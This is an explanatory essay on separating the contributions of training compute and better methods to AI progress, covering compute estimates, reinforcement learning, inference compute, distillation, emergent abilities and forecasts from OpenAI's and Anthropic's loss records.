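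The statement covers only most of the 2026 models, and Anthropic may have used considerably more compute on the largest. It gives an upper bound rather than a figure for each model, so nobody outside the company can use it to calculate a new split between scale and methods. It also counts only the compute in a training run. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

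OpenAI's loss figures are separate evidence that methods have recently improved faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that its pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. Training compute for notable models had been growing about 4.1-fold a year. If that growth produced all of the earlier decline, compute would have had to grow more than 20,000-fold a year to produce the later one with the same methods and data. No developer can do that, so OpenAI must have changed its methods, its training data or both. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a training set richer in code could have lowered that loss more than the loss on other text.

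### What happens to the split if the compute figures are wrong

For closed models, researchers have to rely on estimates of training compute. Errors in the estimates affect the split differently depending on their pattern.

If every compute estimate were too high by the same factor, the estimated yearly efficiency gain would not change, because the error would cancel in comparisons between years. If the excess grew over time, researchers would overestimate how fast compute grew and credit scale with improvements that came from methods.

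If the compute figures for leading models in Ho and colleagues' calculation were right at the start of a two-year period but four times too high at the end, the overstatement would have doubled each year. The true yearly efficiency gain would then be twelvefold instead of the measured sixfold. Methods would supply about 0.42 of the 0.55 units of yearly progress, which is three quarters rather than slightly more than half.

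An error of that size is plausible. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, the commentator Vladimir Nesov revisited an earlier guess that Anthropic had used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain its Opus 4 models, and considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained with less precise numbers, which chips process faster, and had inferred the model's size from its price. Under other reasonable assumptions, the same price and hardware fitted a smaller model and a shorter training run, so Nesov lowered the guess from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion. Neither guess comes from Anthropic, but the revision shows how several small assumptions can multiply into a large error.

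The frontier result in Mertens and colleagues is more open to error because it depends on a single closed model. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, but this estimate would be eight times the size Mohri and colleagues used for the largest training runs to date.

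If GPT-4.5 instead used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute rose about 600-fold. At 0.79 for each tenfold increase, compute's contribution to the log-odds would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, leaving about a quarter of the gain to be explained by something else. Mertens and colleagues also found GPT-4.5 inefficient by OpenAI's standards. An overestimate of its compute would make it look that way, though it also lacked the reasoning training that OpenAI gave some of its other models. Compute would still be the largest single cause of the advance up to early 2025, but it would no longer explain the whole advance.

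Random errors have the opposite effect. When some compute figures are too high and others too low, the fitted relationship between compute and scores is flatter than the true one, so researchers give compute too little credit. The margins on Epoch AI's estimates are wide enough for this to matter too. However, Anthropic's disclosure suggests an error in one direction, which gives scale too much credit for recent closed models.

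### Some methods pay only at scale

Better compute figures would not fully separate the effects of scale and methods, because the benefit of a method can depend on how much compute a developer has. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

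A developer that adopts the design and also moves from the smaller budget to the larger one gets a model as good as one trained the old way with 400,000 times the original compute. If the developer adopts the design first, the design accounts for a factor of 1.1 and scale for the remaining factor of about 364,000. If the budget grows first, scale accounts for a factor of 100,000 and the design for a factor of 4. The final model is the same either way, so we cannot tell from the evidence which division is correct.

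The choice of comparison matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with steadily growing compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no growth when measured against ordinary transformers, over which they keep a constant twofold advantage. The first measure can rise without any new inventions during those years, because each increase in compute widens the gap between transformers and LSTMs.

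The problem is smaller over short periods because compute changes less in one year than in ten, so comparisons between successive models are more reliable than a total for 2012 to 2023. They can still overstate the gain, though. Davidson suspects that companies calculate their yearly gains by asking how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. In another invented example, a company trains with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next, and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the second model, so the gain looks like a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company could train a model with the new methods and the original 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

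### Finding methods takes compute

Developers also need compute to discover better methods. They have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and if its benefit appears only at scale, small experiments won't show it. The finished model's training total excludes this compute, so a study that uses only that total counts the benefit as algorithmic progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

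Progress in methods ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labor, by people or AI systems, and R is the compute available for experiments. Doubling only the compute speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this exact formula.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the previous year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If that additional compute is counted separately, AI's share falls below half. Outsiders have little evidence for checking either number, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that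 METR found most informative.

A model trained with modest compute may still depend on a lot of compute used outside its own training run. Its developer may have run thousands of experiments to find the training method, or used a larger model to write some of the training text. Another developer that learned the method could avoid much of this computation, which is why methods can spread to companies that could not have discovered them.

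### Is scaling losing its force?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and extra computation when the model answers have all raised performance without a larger network. Hooker believes the industry's faith in scale has diverted money and attention from these more promising methods and pushed universities to the margins of the field.

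One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, an open model released in 2023 with more than 22 times as many parameters. Much of this difference comes from Llama's larger training set. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train. A fivefold reduction in compute in under a year is still impressive, and it is close to the average rate that Ho and colleagues found.

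The usual reply is that new small models catch up with older large ones, while new large models move further ahead. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern through early 2025 and concluded that a company without growing access to compute would probably fall behind at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

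Events in 2026 support Hooker's view on the size of training runs. Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each advance needs a much larger run. A rival that used 10²⁶ FLOP with the training recipes of 2024 would get a much weaker model. But these events do not support the stronger claim that compute has stopped mattering. More compute still lowers the loss for any given recipe, and the companies with the best recipes also have a lot of compute for experiments.

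## How much capability is added after pretraining?

Some of the progress credited to better methods comes after pretraining, when the model has finished training on web text and its parameter count is fixed, so researchers can examine that part separately. Since late 2024, developers have mainly added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and long written reasoning before the model answers.

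### Same loss, different scores

Kaplan's December 2026 article comes closest to a natural experiment. It compares models with almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. The table lists the losses and AECI scores that 机器之心 took from the article, along with Epoch AI's score for each model on its public index, the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
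|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a nickname for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that losses are comparable only within one company, because each company measures loss on its own data.

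From GPT-4o to o3, pretraining loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either, yet scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan used these figures to argue against OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss, so Anthropic has a stake in them. But Epoch AI's index ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order, and its 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4) and o1 (140.9 to 143.7) do not overlap.

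OpenAI also updated GPT-4o itself in August and November 2024, and those versions scored 129.1 and 129.4 on the ECI. Six months of ordinary updates added about half a point, while o1, released in December, scored 14 points more than the original. Over a longer period, Mowshowitz saw little difference in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but their ECI scores are 27 points apart. This comparison is less certain because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models and measured loss on a small amount of text.

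Two models with equal loss may still differ in parameter count, but the parameter counts of open models are public. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, so the two are the same size. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for the original V3. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and the version that reasons at length scored 144.8, compared with 139.0 for the one that answers directly.

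Capability can therefore rise a great deal without more parameters or better text prediction. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer answers it makes possible. It also doesn't show whether the same training would have improved a weaker base model as much.

### Learning from checkable tasks

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, often writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before the final answer. The program marks each attempt right or wrong. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and the adjusted model tries again.

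In a common version of this method, the adjustment depends on how an attempt did compared with the others on the same problem:

Advantage = reward − average reward

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so each success has three times as much weight as each failure. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

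If attempts that include checking a result succeed more often, training makes checking more common, so no one has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. The model learns from text it wrote itself, so the method needs no more web pages. The method also changes the values of existing parameters without adding any.

It does need compute. With the usual two operations per active parameter to write each token and six to learn from it, the total is:

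C ≈ 8 × N × T

Here T is the total number of tokens in all the attempts. Suppose a developer has a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters attempt each of a million problems 16 times, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. The attempts would total 160 billion tokens and take 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, about 1.4% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. With a hundred times as many tokens, reinforcement learning would take more compute than pretraining did.

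Long reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, it can do little computation on a hard problem. Writing intermediate steps lets it do more and use earlier results in later steps. This extra computation happens at inference, so it doesn't change the parameters or count as training compute, and the user or the company running the model pays for it again with every answer.

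### A faster trend since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o, which the company had released eleven months earlier. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about three years.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each curve predicted later results. For three of the measures (the ECI, a mathematics index, and METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete), separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times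 as fast as other models.

Progress on a fourth measure, based on the programming test WeirdML, had not sped up. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers. Progress in other kinds of work may have been slower.

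The two growth rates make the timing look more exact than it is. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in the ECI's trend to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the break in METR's measure to October 2024. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer reasoning within a few months of one another, so the trend can't show which mattered most. Equal increases in the ECI may also not represent equal increases in ability, because the index's scale depends on the formula used to calculate it.

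In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast, but only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this account, with Anthropic gaining about 12 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.1, and about 22 points a year between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. One explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Others attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI systems helping with its research. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

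### Is reinforcement learning an expensive way to improve a model?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025) that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, and that the benefit of further training grows slowly.

The argument rests on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a competition mathematics test, using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Measured in log-odds, the second gain is half as large as the first, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training compute. A later chart that includes o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training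 compute.

On these slopes, using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute gives the same gain as making answers about three times as long. Each GPT generation took about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Ord estimated that getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Early gains still took little extra compute, because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had projected similar timing if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months. It would catch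 up with total training compute within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as the total, at about fourfold a year.

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes the poor returns to how little information reinforcement learning (RL) provides per token. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits at the start and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. In RL, a right-or-wrong mark for a whole attempt provides at most 1 bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the mark provides about 0.08 bits. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, around 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times larger.

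These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord cautioned that developers can give partial marks, and that knowing whether an answer was right is usually worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum. He guessed that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks developers choose but adds less breadth than pretraining. Recent gains have been concentrated in mathematics and programming, which is consistent with his guess, but the available tests also cover those subjects best.

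In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepted much of his argument but objected that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so long answers need not stay expensive. It also called the data on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts, so Ord had to read the slopes from the spacing of the axes.

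The slope may also be shallow because models write longer attempts as training continues, so each round takes more compute. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of rounds, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many rounds. The slope would then be half what it would be at a constant length, even if each round improved the model just as much.

Ord expected low-compute gains from reinforcement learning to end after about one more tenfold scale-up. Progress has not slowed since. The best ECI score was 150.3 when Ord wrote in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 eight months later. Better pretraining may explain part of that rise, since Mowshowitz dates OpenAI's recent improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3, released in February 2026. But GPT-5.2, which preceded that improvement, scored 3.3 points higher than GPT-5, released four months earlier. Ord's slopes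 may be right for the models they describe, but they were a poor guide to how soon progress would slow.

### How scores rise with inference compute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, directly measured the effect of inference compute in *More compute, more capability*. Its researchers gave models increasingly large token budgets for each task and recorded how many tasks the models completed. The models worked as agents, taking many steps and using tools.

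Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Budgets of up to 5 million tokens improved results on a set of difficult academic questions by about 22%. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

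AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The same model can therefore seem seven times as capable by this measure if the tester allows twenty times as many tokens.

That compute is usually still small compared with training. A model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process 50 million tokens, so the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 would cover almost 900,000 such attempts. For one important task, a user can therefore get a large gain with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a better model. The comparison is very different for a service that handles billions of requests, because the extra compute adds up across them.

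More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A model that gets no useful feedback may produce more text without finding its mistakes.

Newer models also gained more from the same extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, progress in AISI's cybersecurity tests was about 60% faster with budgets of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Epoch AI's scores are weaker evidence of the same trend. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation on each answer. The Pro version's lead over the standard one grew from 0.3 points for GPT-5 to 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5, though the margins of error overlap.

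The ability to use a long answer well thus comes partly from training. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers proposed in December 2026 that models differ in this ability, and that improving it can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss hardly changes. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had received less review than its usual research. The hypothesis would explain how o1 and GPT-4o could have the same loss but such different scores. It also means that the contributions of reinforcement learning and inference compute are hard to separate, since each makes the other more useful.

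### Learning from a larger model

A developer can also improve a small model (the student) by distilling a more capable one (the teacher). In the simplest form, the teacher answers a large set of questions and the developer trains the student to predict those answers token by token. A developer with full access to the teacher can instead train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the single token the teacher outputs.

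The student model can learn good reasoning from the teacher's answers instead of discovering it through thousands of failed attempts. DeepSeek tried both approaches in 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model did much better at competition mathematics after training on R1's answers than after reinforcement learning.

The student's own training compute is then a poor measure of what produced its abilities. For example, a developer might pretrain a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and then train it on 10 billion tokens written by a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3.

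| Work | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Writing the teacher's answers | 7.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the student on them | 4.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Pretraining the teacher | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Distillation adds less than 0.2% to the student's training compute, even including the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. Adding the teacher's pretraining would make the total 5.6 times as large. Attributing all of that pretraining to one student would overstate the student's share, because a teacher can train many students and serve customers. But leaving out the teacher's pretraining makes the small model look far more efficient than the process that created it, and outsiders often can't correct for this because developers seldom disclose which teachers they used.

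A small model that matches last year's large one may have been distilled from a large model, which someone had to train first. Distillation explains less of the gains at the frontier, where a developer has no stronger public model to copy, although the developer may have a stronger private one.

### How much depends on the pretrained model?

Defenders of scale have a good reply to the same-loss comparison. Pachocki believes that later training mostly harnesses what pretraining has already produced. If so, o1's training drew out abilities that GPT-4o's base model already had, and the same training would have done little for a weak base model.

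Reinforcement learning depends on what a model can already do, because the model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce the solution. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 15% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000, that falls to 0.16%, and almost all the compute goes to attempts it learns nothing from. Developers can begin with easier problems or show the model worked examples, but better pretraining makes more problems usable from the start.

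The scores also show that pretraining still adds capability. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, and its AECI score was 10 points above GPT-4o's. Some of the difference may come from nine months of improvements in post-training, but the updates to GPT-4o suggest that such improvements added little without reasoning training.

A direct test would be to give base models with different losses the same post-training. Two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, come close to this because they entered post-training in the same batch, according to 机器之心. Fable 5.2 had the lower loss, 0.237 against 0.243, and the higher AECI score, 179.4 against 177.4. Over a longer period, the score mostly rose as the loss fell. From Fable 5 in June to Anthropic's best internal model in November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3.

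Even so, loss and score are only loosely linked. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and an unreleased model from August scored below Opus 5.5 although its loss was lower. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Better pretraining makes a high score easier to reach, but a developer can still add a lot of capability to a model whose pretraining has hardly changed.

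A base model also doesn't have to be large to be good enough for this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, scored 136.8 on the ECI in August 2025. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out six months earlier, scored 137.6. The smaller model's score is uncertain, with an interval from 127 to 139, and the model may have been trained on the outputs of larger ones. Even if so, its parameters were enough to store what it learned, and anyone can run it without those larger models.

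## Can capability be predicted from scale?

A developer has to choose the size of a training run before it knows how good the model will be. It may want to forecast the pretraining loss from a given amount of compute, or the tasks a model with that loss will be able to do. Investors and governments often ask when some model will reach a particular ability. Researchers have forecast loss much more accurately than abilities or dates.

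### Forecasting the loss

OpenAI published a striking forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It trained smaller models with the same method as GPT-4, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L = a × C^(−k) + c

C is training compute, a and k are fitted constants, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. It measured loss on its own code, kept out of the training text. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

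Such forecasts work because the part of the loss above c shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in compute. That fraction is about 34% with the corrected Chinchilla constants and the best split between parameters and text. Suppose c is 1.82 and a small run ends with a loss of 2.82, a gap of 1.00. With 10,000 times the compute, the gap shrinks to 0.19 and the loss to 2.01. A developer that estimated k 10% too low would have forecast 2.05, an error of only 2%.

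Lowering the loss from 2.05 to 2.01 at this point takes about 2.5 times as much compute, so a forecast that misses the loss by only 2% can still badly misjudge the value of the run.

The forecast also applies only to the training recipe used in the small runs. A developer that changes its training text or optimizer needs to repeat the small runs and fit a new curve.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

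Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but scores on some tasks don't rise smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP.

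Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets a whole answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. The table applies this to a ten-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token of the answer | Chance of a fully correct answer |
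|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

The loss almost halves between the first two rows, but the score on a 100-question test would rise only from zero to about three. Most of the improvement in the score comes later, when the loss has little further to fall.

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the models' arithmetic scores improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labeled emergent in the BIG-bench collection appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

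All-or-nothing scoring accounts for many of the jumps in measured ability, but knowing this doesn't make abilities easy to forecast. Users care about fully correct answers, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same text. On some tests, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and this threshold remained under smoother scoring rules. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size.

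A sensible forecaster would therefore measure something that changes smoothly in small models and convert it into a score afterwards. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

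The same report describes a task, called hindsight neglect, on which extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. It tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### How often do forecasts for single tasks hold?

Many researchers now forecast task scores in two steps. They use parameter and token counts to predict a model's loss on a task's correct answers, then use a second curve to convert that loss into accuracy. Meta did this for Llama 3.1 405B using models trained on up to 10²² FLOP, and slightly underestimated the 405B model's score on a set of school science questions.

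Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Their small models used about 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to forecast, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four tasks, they predicted the accuracy of both models to within 2 percentage points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on the harder-to-predict tasks often also fluctuated a lot during training.

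In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) showed the smooth relationship between loss and performance that forecasts of capability from scale assume. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend. Small changes in the experimental setup could also change a task's trend completely.

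Those models were small, and a small model's scores are of little use for forecasting while it is still guessing. Better curves may also improve forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law in compute described the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular tests for models of up to 17 billion parameters. It extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which an error in the first curve carries over into the second. However, the study kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, so this is again a forecast within one training recipe.

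Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much progress a forecaster misses by assuming that training text and model design will stay the same. They took a published model design and a public text collection from successive years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses were not comparable between models trained on different text, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the newer text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and replacing the model design improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to roughly 44 times the compute. A forecaster who knew in 2019 exactly how much compute a developer would use in 2025 would still have missed this entire gain.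 Patel and Han expect better text to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre pages, so the figure may not apply to frontier models.

Post-training adds another source of error. Kaplan wrote that a developer can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o, although a forecast based on loss alone would have given them nearly the same score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

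Even an accurate forecast of a model's benchmark score may be a poor forecast of how much useful work it can do. A March 2026 research note from METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming ability.

### OpenAI's record of 13 models

All these forecasts start from a known amount of compute. Forecasting capability by date also requires predicting how much compute developers will buy and which methods they will invent. OpenAI's loss record, published in November 2026, shows that the pace can change suddenly.

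The 13 models' losses on OpenAI's unseen code are in natural-log units (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026), so a loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the true next token. The table gives this probability for GPT-4.5's loss and for the loss levels reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the true token |
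|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Pachocki linked GPT-3.5's level with fluent conversation. So about ten percentage points of probability separate a fluent chatbot from a system that does new mathematics. Pachocki matched levels to abilities after the models existed. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

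Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, with slopes of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year since, a sevenfold increase. They left out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted. The ratio between the slopes depends on the fitting method, and according to Techkoll, METR now gives a range of four to ten times.

Under scaling laws, steady growth in compute should reduce loss by less each year. If compute grows about fourfold a year and training methods stay the same, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the gap between the loss and its theoretical minimum shrinks by about 22% a year. A loss 0.20 above that minimum would fall by 0.044 in the first year, 0.034 in the second and 0.027 in the third.

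Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. OpenAI has not published that chart, and without it outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods or training text.

### Did AI speed up the research?

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's researchers began to get much more help from AI. This is plausible because METR found that AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. But METR's assessment did not cover OpenAI, and METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

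*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) discusses a report that OpenAI published in November about its own research. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, and a naive reading of the amount of code written per person would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of compute could explain this, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for chips to run it. They may also be choosing better experiments, which a count would not show.

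The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because the loss began to fall faster in February and the steep rise in tool use came after July. A model that appears in February also depends on research from months earlier. AI assistance may have helped sustain the faster pace, but given these figures, it is unlikely to have started it.

### Or did OpenAI catch up after a delay?

In *gw's Shortform*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026) proposed a more ordinary cause, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied all the improvements it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, almost exactly when the loss began to fall faster.

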